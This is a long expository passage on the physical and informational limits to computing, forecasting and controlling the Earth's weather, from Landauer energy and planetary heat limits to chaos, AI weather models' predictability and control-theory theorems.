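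Coarser descriptions have no such problem. The record of every millimetre eddy has 10^30 bits, and erasing it takes at least 2.9 billion joules, about the energy in 80 litres of petrol. The smallest eddies change in roughly a fifteenth of a second, so rewriting the record that often would take at least 43 gigawatts. For the kilometre grid, the minimum energy to erase the state once is less than a millionth of a joule. Klocke and colleagues' run used about a million joules for each ten-second step, roughly five trillion times that minimum. Part of the gap comes from the many intermediate calculations for each value, and the rest leaves a lot of room for more efficient chips.

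The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so *reversible computing* could in principle avoid it. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. A reversible gate has enough extra output to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine made of reversible steps can do any computation, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear its working memory. Such a machine has to waste less energy the slower it runs.

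A monitoring system can't avoid erasure so easily, because new readings keep coming in. Running the computer backwards clears the results of its calculations but not data that arrived from outside. Once its memory is full, the system must either add more or erase old readings. It can compress them first, but erasing each remaining bit still takes the full minimum energy.

### How much heat the Earth can take

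All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. To work out how many microscopic robots people could run, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how much extra heat the planet could withstand. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he put the limit at about 10^15 watts, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. That would allow about ten kilograms of continuously working nanorobots for each of ten billion people.

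Freitas's limit of 10^15 watts is about 2 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air initially adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the surface by around 3 degrees. If added heat had the same effect per watt, 10^15 watts would mean about 1.5 degrees of warming.

A separate calculation gives a similar result. The Earth must radiate away the 240 watts per square metre it absorbs from the Sun, and another 2 watts per square metre would raise that by 0.8 percent. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet would have to warm by about 0.2 percent, or half a degree. Extra water vapour, melting ice and other feedbacks roughly triple that warming.

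The limit of 10^15 watts is therefore a judgement about how much warming people will tolerate, and nothing abrupt happens at that level. Freitas based it loosely on the heat from vegetation and on climatologists' speculation that twice as much heat might melt the polar ice caps. By 2019 human activity had produced a net heating effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, mostly through greenhouse gases. A planetary computer's heat would add to this effect, so a cautious owner might choose a much lower limit.

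Freitas argues that giant sunshades couldn't raise the heat limit without devastating photosynthesis. That looks wrong for heat near his own figure, which shades could offset by blocking 0.8 percent of the absorbed sunlight. At 10^16 watts, they would have to block about 8 percent, and his objection would be much more serious.

The amount of heat added also depends on the power source. Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels on dark ground or floating on the sea mostly use sunlight that the surface would have absorbed anyway, so they add little heat. But dark panels on bright desert sand absorb more sunlight than the sand would, and this extra energy can equal or exceed the electricity they produce.

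Today's supercomputers could reach the limit of 10^15 watts long before the minimum energy needed to erase bits mattered. A one-metre model that kept pace with the weather would release about 2 × 10^14 watts, and one running at ten times that speed would release almost twice the limit. At the Landauer limit, 10^15 watts would be enough to erase 3.5 × 10^35 bits a second, so the record of every millimetre eddy could be rewritten 350,000 times a second.

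### Computing off the planet

A computer in space can radiate its heat without warming the Earth, and Freitas concludes that only expansion into space can ultimately avoid his limit. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the computer needs large radiators. A flat panel at 300 kelvin emits about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Radiating 10^15 watts would take 1.1 million square kilometres of panel, about twice the area of France, plus an even larger area of solar cells to supply the power.

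Doubling the temperature of the radiators would cut their area to a sixteenth, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat, or some of the power would have to be used to pump heat away from them. Colder chips have a lower Landauer limit, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 30 kelvin is a tenth of that at 300 kelvin. But each square metre of radiator emits 10,000 times less power at 30 kelvin, so the same rate of erasure requires 1,000 times the area.

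Distance also adds delay. A signal takes at least 240 milliseconds to travel to a computer in geostationary orbit and back, and about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. These delays hardly matter for a ten-day forecast, but a missile would travel 18 kilometres during the round trip to the Moon.

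## How far ahead the Earth can be predicted

More computing power can produce a forecast sooner and in finer detail, but it can't remove the errors in the measurements the forecast starts from. These errors grow so slowly in some systems that astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, but in others they grow until the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. The time this takes is called the *predictability limit*. Most estimates put it at two to three weeks for large weather systems, and it is much shorter for a thunderstorm.

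### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works out the limit for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are 5 centimetres wide. Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least d ÷ R. A bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk its error is at least

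2 × (d ÷ R) × L = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In 12 bounces, an error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk might miss it. The rules are simple geometry, and a more intelligent player could not do any better with the same starting error.

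Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow an 80-gram ball rolling at a metre a second to reach the first disk with an error as small as about 10^-17 metres, though vibrating atoms in the disks would probably limit precision long before that. AI Impacts cites the principle to claim that nobody could ever place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That is too strong for such a heavy object, but even the ten-million-fold improvement in precision would add only ten bounces.

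Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, which keeps it away from the region where it bounces unpredictably. Each catch removes the accumulated error, as a new temperature reading does for a thermostat.

### What a better sensor buys

The Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small error grows, turns this example into a general rule. If λ is the largest exponent of a system, a starting error δ₀ grows after time t to about δ₀ × e^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time gives

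T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(Δ ÷ δ₀)

In the pinball game λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerable error of 2.4 centimetres, the formula gives:

| Starting error | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres (one atom) | 12 |

From each row to the next, the starting error shrinks by a factor of a thousand and the forecast lengthens by 4.3 bounces, which is ln(1000) ÷ λ. Forecast time grows only with the logarithm of the sensor's precision, so multiplying the precision by a given factor always adds the same number of bounces.

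If errors in the weather doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. At that rate, predicting the weather a year ahead would take starting errors about 10^110 times smaller than the tolerable error. This doubling formula holds only while errors stay small, though it implies that a good enough sensor could forecast any date. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains why the formula is nearly useless for turbulent air.

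### Small errors that grow faster

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that, in a flow with eddies of many sizes, two nearly identical states become within a fixed time as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This was a more drastic claim than the one in his best-known paper, from 1963, on chaos in a simple model of a heated fluid. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, complain that physicists and mathematicians widely misread the 1969 paper as an application of the 1963 one.

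The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. An eddy's *turnover time*, roughly how long air takes to cross it, is its size divided by the speed of the air in it. In three-dimensional turbulence the typical speed grows as the cube root of the size, so the turnover time grows as the size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Once an error has scrambled eddies of one size, it scrambles those twice as large in about one turnover time of the larger eddies.

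Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, give typical values for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. The largest eddies there are a kilometre across and move at 3.42 metres a second, so they turn over in 292 seconds. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

292 + 184 + 116 + 73 + 46 + … = 292 ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 790 seconds

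The sum is about 13 minutes, and the five terms written out make up 90 percent of it. Measuring every eddy down to 62 metres across would therefore make it possible to predict the kilometre-wide eddies about 12 minutes ahead. Measuring everything down to a millimetre would add only another 80 seconds.

The logarithmic formula applies again to errors too small to disturb even the smallest eddies, but Valadão and colleagues show why this doesn't help. Such errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly the turnover time of the smallest eddies, which is a fiftieth of a second with the values above. Extending the forecast by another 292 seconds would require an error about 10^6,500 times smaller.

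At scales above a few hundred kilometres, the typical speed instead grows roughly in proportion to size, so large and small eddies take about the same time to turn over. Each halving of the scale then adds another full turnover time to the sum, which has no upper limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* includes this in the main objection to the 1969 calculation, which emphasised the two-thirds rule at scales where theory and observation support the proportional rule. Forecasts are still limited, because the real atmosphere has both kinds of motion. Errors spread quickly from gusts to clusters of storms, and then more slowly to the pressure systems on a weather map.

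### Noise from the air's own molecules

Even a system that knew the wind in every cubic millimetre of air would not know the random motions of the molecules, which never average out completely. *Effect of thermal fluctuations on spectra and predictability* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard formula in its simulations for the typical random velocity of a volume V of gas, √(kT ÷ ρV), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and ρ the density. For a cubic millimetre of air near the ground, this is about two millionths of a metre a second. The smallest eddies in the example above move at about three centimetres a second, or 15,000 times faster. An error that grows by a factor of e every fiftieth of a second would grow from the first speed to the second in a fifth of a second.

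Bandak and colleagues asked whether this noise could go on to disturb the largest eddies. Solving the full equations of fluid motion, the Navier–Stokes equations, takes far too much computing for turbulence as strong as the atmosphere's, so they used a *shell model* named Sabra, which represents all eddies of a given size by a single complex number. Each size is half the one before, and eddies of neighbouring sizes exchange energy by rules that imitate turbulence. The model doesn't include geography or individual gusts.

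The researchers ran the simulation many times from the same starting state, changing only the molecular noise. The runs came to differ at every scale. At the scale they examined, the velocities varied 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the noise could have caused directly. For eddies of ten centimetres and more, the time until they became random depended only on their size and on how fast the turbulence was losing energy. Their formula gives about two seconds for an eddy the size of a coffee mug and 17 minutes for one a kilometre wide, close to the 13 minutes from the rough calculation.

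As the turbulence grew stronger and the noise relatively weaker, the spread of outcomes settled into a fixed probability distribution instead of shrinking. The distribution was the same for both kinds of noise tested. Physicists call this *spontaneous stochasticity*, meaning that a flow stays random even in the limit where the noise that triggers the randomness and the viscosity that smooths the flow both vanish. Eyink and Goldenfeld give the example of candle smoke, which nobody expects to billow the same way each time.

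The shell model is a big simplification, and Bandak and colleagues say their conclusion for real fluids depends on confirmation in the full equations. Later work has come closer to those equations but has not settled the question. Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025), in *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, kept the form of the three-dimensional equations but calculated only a sparse set of waves, with geometrically growing gaps between them. They found the same lasting randomness, both from a rough starting state and from a smooth one that later broke down. They noted that nobody had yet looked for it in the complete three-dimensional equations, even on a computer. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes the same climb from small eddies to large ones in a finite total time, but also uses a simplified chain of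 scales.

Ma and colleagues tested the first part of the process more directly. They simulated a turbulent gas as a collection of moving particles, so the noise arose by itself. Runs that differed only in this noise diverged at larger and larger scales. But the simulated turbulence was far weaker than the atmosphere's, so the experiment can't show that the forecast time stops depending on the size of the noise.

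Eyink and Goldenfeld reviewed the evidence at the end of 2025 and found the numerical results for realistic fluid equations most impressive in two special cases, where streams slide past each other and where a heavy fluid rests on a lighter one. Laboratory experiments that track pairs of particles released close together remain inconclusive.

Valadão and colleagues found that in the Sabra model, viscosity first weakens any disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies, sometimes until it is weaker than molecular noise. The forecast still fails, because the noise grows instead.

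Real instruments miss so much that forecasts fail long before molecular noise matters, but that noise would limit even a perfect set of instruments. If the shell-model result holds for air, recording every millimetre eddy would not extend the forecast much. Extending it further would require a record of every molecule, which would be impossibly large.

### Two weeks or three

Theory implies that weather forecasts must eventually fail, but as Lorenz (1975) noted, it doesn't determine how fast. Most estimates come from running a model twice from slightly different states and timing how long the two runs take to diverge. As Lorenz (1982) explained, the difference between the runs is the error a forecaster would make by assuming one state when the other was true.

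In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) trace the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report on an early global model, in which errors doubled every five days. They also collect several later estimates, which the table compares with their own and with a much shorter limit for rain.

| Evidence | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
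| Early global model, 1966 | Growth of small errors | about 14 days |
| Modern model with starting errors cut tenfold, 2019 | Forecast skill in the middle latitudes | about 15 days |
| Almost identical runs of models that simulate storm clouds directly | When the difference between runs stops growing | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts, 2015 | Skill of the average | about 23 days |
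| AI model started with hindsight | Useful skill for large pressure patterns | 27.5 days |
| Rain from storm clouds | Skill for local rain | 1 to 2 days |

The rain figure comes from *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), which also explains that the two-week limit traditionally applies to forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is usually around 5.5 kilometres, and maps of it show the large waves and pressure systems that steer the weather. A forecast can therefore place a low-pressure system correctly ten days ahead even when it can't show which towns will get a thunderstorm.

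The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An average of many forecasts stays skillful longer than any single forecast because averaging removes the details on which they disagree. The runs that simulate storm clouds give the most direct evidence of the limit, but they assume a perfect model, so a real forecast should do worse.

Researchers also disagree about which errors limit forecasts most. In forecasts of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that regional weather forecasts may often be limited by errors in the large-scale pattern rather than by errors that spread up from the smallest eddies. If so, better measurements of large features could still improve forecasts.

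### A month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, could forecast if it began from the best possible starting state. They used records of the atmosphere's state at two times each day in 2020, a year not in the model's training data. From each state, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. They then adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process up to 100 times. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time.

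The method improved all 732 forecasts. At ten days it cut the average squared error by 86 percent, or the typical error by about 63 percent. In a subset of 61 cases adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts of large pressure patterns kept useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33 days. The changes were no larger than the usual uncertainty in the recorded weather. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that the records understate this circulation.

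This method can't produce a real forecast, because it needs the following month's weather to find the starting state. A good starting state can exist even if nobody can identify it in time. In the pinball game, almost any sequence of 30 bounces has an exact aim that would produce it. Somebody could calculate that aim after seeing the sequence, but no player could set the launcher precisely enough to use it.

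The experiment suggests something similar for the weather. Vonich and Hakim stopped the main set of adjustments at 14 days because longer forecasts needed changes too fine for single-precision arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits. The 32-day cases needed about 16 digits, while thermometers and satellites measure to far fewer than seven.

They also fed the adjusted states into a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the weather records, both models should have improved about equally. Pangu-Weather improved most at four days, when its squared error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct the records and partly compensate for GraphCast's faults. Pangu-Weather also accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast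 uses, which may explain some of the difference. This comparison used the states adjusted over 14 days, so it doesn't independently check the results for the third and fourth weeks.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

The 33-day result also depends on whether GraphCast's errors grow as they do in the real atmosphere. Several studies have tested whether AI weather models reproduce the *butterfly effect* in Lorenz's 1969 sense, in which the smallest errors grow fastest.

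In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) added disturbances of different sizes to the same starting weather. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, large and small disturbances grew at the same steady rate, as in ordinary chaos. Reducing the starting error would therefore keep extending the AI models' forecasts, whereas each further reduction extends a physics-based forecast by less.

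The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on a toy system of 8 slow variables joined to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on every variable at every time step showed something like it, and its forecasts were about seven times worse. Models trained on data without the small eddies apparently learn the eddies' average influence but not the errors they cause.

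A test on Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. The model has four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With the one-hour version, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the toy system, because the one-hour version also compounds its own mistakes 24 times a day.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards. One model reconstructed the weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the matching forecast. This should be nearly impossible, because friction erases information as time moves forwards, and reversing it would magnify every error. The result suggests that these models simulate a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

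In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, failed most clearly. In the other three, the differences between forecasts at the 400-kilometre scale were already as large as they could get at the start, which left little room for rapid growth there. The study used only one starting date.

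GraphCast has the same defect. When Vonich and Hakim added small random disturbances to it, the disturbances shrank at first and then doubled about once a day, without the initial burst of growth. Their experiment therefore can't show how long forecasts would last in a model that included that burst. The missing burst may also have made the hindsight search easier. With errors doubling daily, a change of one part in a million grows to full size in about 20 days, so a search that uses the weather that later occurred could find tiny changes that make up for influences the model leaves out.

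Vonich and Hakim argue instead that if small eddies scrambled the large patterns within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month. Their forecasts followed the real weather, not another run of the same model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large scales only weakly, in which case the model's lack of a butterfly effect is not much of a defect. They add that the search succeeded in every case, and that the starting states contained only 1.6 percent as many numbers as the weather they had to match. But weather at neighbouring places and times is closely related, so this percentage overstates how hard the match was.

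A better test would use the adjusted states to start a physics-based model that simulates storm clouds. An even better one would find such states without knowing the future. Until someone runs either test, the result gives reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast a month ahead. A system for steering the weather would need its predictions before the event, so two to three weeks is still the best figure for how far ahead large patterns can be predicted.

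### What stays predictable

Harbour authorities can publish tables of high water years ahead because the Moon and Sun drive the tides on a known schedule, and friction damps small disturbances in the water instead of amplifying them. A storm can still push the sea metres above the predicted level, and this extra height can be predicted only as far ahead as the wind.

The planets' orbits are chaotic, but an error in the Earth's predicted position grows only roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today would become 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in about 100 million years. Low satellites are much harder to predict because they pass through the thin upper atmosphere, which expands when the Sun is active. A forecast of their position can be wrong by kilometres within days.

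Seasonal averages are partly predictable for two reasons. The first is that random variations mostly cancel out over a season. Suppose the temperature somewhere typically strays four degrees from normal for about a week at a time. A season of 13 weeks contains about 13 independent variations, so its average typically strays by 4 ÷ √13, or 1.1 degrees. A forecaster who predicts the average of past seasons will therefore typically be off by about a degree.

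The ocean makes some longer forecasts possible because it changes more slowly than the air. Its top three metres hold about as much heat as the whole atmosphere. An El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, changes the odds of rain and drought on several continents, and forecasters can often predict this some months ahead. They can say that a wet winter has become more likely, but not which days will be wet.

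Climate statistics depend more on the energy that enters and leaves the planet than on the starting state. Anyone can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, because the northern hemisphere will get more sunlight. Two runs of a climate model that start from slightly different states will produce different weather on any given day in 2060 but nearly the same average global temperature for that decade. The largest uncertainties are how strongly clouds and other feedbacks respond to warming and how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

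Forecast probabilities can also be reliable when individual outcomes cannot be predicted. If 15 of a weather centre's 50 parallel forecasts bring a hurricane ashore in a particular province, the centre can give the chance of landfall there as 30 percent. People can check such probabilities by collecting many forecasts that gave a 30 percent chance and seeing whether the event happened about 30 percent of the time. Bandak and colleagues found that they could predict the distribution of outcomes in their shell model but not the outcome of any single run.

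Beyond the predictability limit, forecast probabilities settle to the long-run frequencies for the season. An electricity company can still use them to decide how much spare capacity to build, but nobody can use them in May to predict whether it will rain on a particular day in July.

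## Limits that bind any controller

A practised person can keep a broom balanced on their palm for more than a minute, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning a minute from now. The person watches the broom and moves their hand before it leans too far, so they only need to predict its motion for the fraction of a second until the next correction takes effect. A system that controlled the weather could in principle work the same way, but it would need enough different responses, enough information and a short enough delay before each correction takes effect. Several theorems set minimum requirements for these.

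### Enough different responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety* in the 1950s, using "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities. Suppose a disturbance moves the hour hand of a clock forward from twelve by 0 to 11 hours, and a controller tries to return it to twelve. The controller can see the hand but has only three buttons, which move it forward by 0, 4 or 8 hours. At best, it can leave the hand at twelve, one, two or three, depending on the disturbance.

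The proof is a counting argument. With twelve disturbances and three responses, the controller has to use at least one response for four or more of the disturbances. Any one button leaves different disturbances at different positions, so at least four outcomes remain:

outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses

Measured in bits, the disturbance has a variety of log₂ 12, or about 3.6. The buttons can remove at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, so at least 2 bits remain.

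The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. A thick wall violates this assumption because it evens out many kinds of outdoor weather without responding to any of them. The number of possible response sequences also grows with each decision. A boiler that can only be on or off has 2^60 possible sequences over sixty decisions.

The law covers only disturbances that affect the owner's target. Setting each of the 10^12 values in the kilometre-scale Earth model independently would take about 10^12 independent adjustments, while holding the average global temperature steady might take one. A fleet of aircraft that could either seed a cloud or not each hour would have 1,024 possible sequences in ten hours, enough in principle to steer a hurricane to any one of a thousand stretches of coast. But the law doesn't account for the strength of each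 response, and all 1,024 sequences might leave the hurricane on almost the same path.

### Does a controller need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), their theorem covers only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a *homomorphic image* of the system, a simplified copy in which many states of the system can correspond to a single state of the regulator. The theorem therefore does not imply that a planetary controller needs a detailed simulation of the planet.

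To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always using the same one. If they lead to the same outcome, it could drop one and be simpler. The best simple regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state, like a lookup table. A thermostat's table has two rows, on when cold and off when warm, and this counts as a model of the room.

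*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "good" loosely, and that their proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in their paper's title. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which no planetary controller would. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as readings arrive. But other interpretations are possible, and the beliefs needn't describe the regulator's real surroundings.

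Control engineers have a narrower result, the *internal model principle*. To hold a ship exactly on course in a steady crosswind of unknown strength, an autopilot must keep a running total of its past errors, which builds up until the rudder balances the wind. In effect, the autopilot models a single fact, that the wind is steady, and needs no model of the sea. A planetary controller would similarly need to model the disturbances it had to cancel, which could be a small part of what happens on the planet.

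### Enough bits per second

Suppose the temperature in a chemical reactor is unstable, so that any error grows by half every minute, and random disturbances add or remove up to one degree a minute. Without control, an error would grow more than 3,000-fold in 20 minutes. A sensor sends the controller one bit each minute, either "too hot" or "too cold", and the controller responds by cooling or heating the reactor by three degrees.

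If the error starts at four degrees or less, removing up to three degrees per cycle is enough to keep it from ending any cycle above four. In the worst case, an error of four degrees grows to six, the controller removes three, and a disturbance adds one, which brings the error back to four.

The example uses a method from *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018). The paper proves that if an error is multiplied by *a* at each step, the sensor must have more than *a* different messages to choose from. Two messages are enough for an error that grows by a factor of 1.5, but an error that doubles needs three. Each step stretches the range of possible errors by a factor of *a*, and M messages can divide that range into only M pieces. If M is no larger than *a*, the pieces are on average at least as wide as the range was before the step, and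 new disturbances widen them further.

A rare, very large disturbance would defeat the simple method, because the controller would keep making three-degree corrections to an error of perhaps a hundred degrees. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor use an occasional bit to report whether the error has left its expected range. If it has, the controller stops correcting and tests wider and wider ranges until one contains the error. The procedure still uses only one bit per step.

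The general version is the *data-rate theorem*. A system with many values can have several directions in which errors grow. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the factors by which errors grow in each direction at every step, then

bits per step > log₂ |λ₁| + log₂ |λ₂| + …

where the sum includes only factors greater than 1. A system with growth factors of 4, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step, because errors in the third direction shrink without help. As Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, explain, the proof follows the volume of the region that the state could be in. Unstable directions expand this volume and each message reduces it. The rate has to exceed the bound only on average over a long time, and any rate above it is enough to keep the error from growing without limit. Franceschetti, Khojasteh and Win, in *The Many Facets of Information in Networked Estimation and Control*,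 describe versions for nonlinear systems.

The theorem hardly limits control of the weather at the kilometre scale. Suppose, at the extreme, that errors doubled every hour in 10^12 separate directions, one for each value in the kilometre-scale model. Control would take 10^12 bits an hour, or 280 megabits a second, less than half of what one of ICEYE's newest satellites can send to the ground. Controlling every millimetre eddy could take up to 2 × 10^30 bits a second, the capacity of about 10^17 optical fibres. But the theorem assumes that the sensors can measure what matters and that the actuators can push in every unstable direction, and in the atmosphere both are much harder to achieve than a data rate of 280 megabits a second.

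Messages also have to arrive reliably. If errors double at each step, their squares quadruple, so the average squared error grows without limit when a link loses more than a quarter of its messages at random, however many bits the rest contain. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) proves a general rule for links whose capacity varies. A rival could therefore defeat such a controller by jamming enough of its messages, without destroying any sensors.

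A controller can sometimes work with fewer bits than the formula requires, because when a message arrives also carries information. If a sensor transmits only when the temperature crosses a threshold, silence indicates that the temperature has not crossed it. This timing information helps less as delays get longer.

### Precision takes more information

Keeping a noisy system close to its target is harder than stopping its errors from growing without limit. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a controller needs to keep the system that close. Information must flow from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the controller were switched off.

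Their simplest example is a switch that flips by itself about once a second while a controller tries to keep it off. The table applies their formula.

| Share of time in the "off" position | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0.5 bits a second |
| 90 percent | 2.5 bits a second |
| 99 percent | 6.5 bits a second |
| 99.9 percent | 9.9 bits a second |

Perfect control would require information at an infinite rate. The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips the switch the wrong way, because always avoiding this mistake would require knowing the switch's position more reliably.

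A controller can achieve a crude goal with very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer toward food using about 0.01 bits per second.

### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a closed-loop controller can gain over an open-loop one. They measure success by how far the controller lowers the system's entropy, meaning the number of bits needed to specify which state it is in:

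reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information measured

For example, suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't improve the odds. One look provides one bit of information, and a controller that turns the coin over whenever it shows tails will always end up with heads, which removes the coin's one bit of entropy. If the look gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up heads 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy.

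In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that once a closed-loop controller has taken a measurement, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that started with less uncertainty. The measurement lowers the uncertainty by the amount of information it provides, and the action that follows can't lower it by more than the best open-loop action would.

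Some systems need no measurements because they lose entropy by themselves. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. The Earth's average temperature behaves a little like this because a warmer planet radiates more heat. In a chaotic system, by contrast, uncertainty can grow no matter what an open-loop controller (one that acts without measurements) does.

### Controlling what nobody can forecast

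Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, a standard toy model of chaos that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r × x × (1 − x). When r is 4, a value of 0.75 stays the same, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But 0.749 becomes 0.752, so the error doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. The error keeps roughly doubling, and after about ten steps a forecast of x is useless.

A controller can still hold x near 0.75 indefinitely. When x is 0.749, lowering r from 4 to 3.989 for one step gives 3.989 × 0.749 × 0.251, or 0.7499. The controller then measures x and adjusts r again, each time by a fraction of a percent.

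Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that when an error doubles at each step, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep it from growing. Forecasting a hundred steps ahead would take about a hundred extra bits of precision in the first measurement, which no instrument could provide. A controller can collect those hundred bits one at a time, because its forecast only has to last until its next correction takes effect.

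The method that the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke developed has limits that matter for the weather. It can only keep a system on a path the system could already follow by itself, and the controller has to wait until the system comes close to that path. A single number soon comes near 0.75, but the atmosphere might take far too long to come close to a chosen global pattern.

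Feedback can also reduce the drag of a turbulent fluid along a wall without controlling the whole flow. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies information theory to one such method, in which sensors detect fluid moving toward or away from the wall, and the wall blows or sucks fluid in the opposite direction. The controller doesn't need to predict where each eddy will be a minute later, because it only has to reduce the average drag.

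### How delay multiplies errors

If an error doubles in time T and a correction takes effect after a delay d, the error has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(d ÷ T)

The doubling times in this table are illustrative. The delay of 134 milliseconds is the shortest possible time for a signal to travel along the surface to the far side of the Earth and back.

| Situation | Error doubles every | Delay | Growth before correction |
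|---|---|---|---|
| Large weather pattern | day | 6 hours | 1.2 times |
| Storm cloud | hour | 6 hours | 64 times |
| Millisecond runaway, controller on the far side of the Earth | millisecond | 134 milliseconds | 2 × 10^40 times |
| Millisecond runaway, controller one kilometre away | millisecond | 7 microseconds | 1.005 times |

The correction has to be larger by the same factor. A six-hour delay is therefore a small handicap in controlling a large weather pattern but a serious one for a storm cloud. No central controller, however intelligent, could stop a process that doubles every millisecond unless it acted before the process began.

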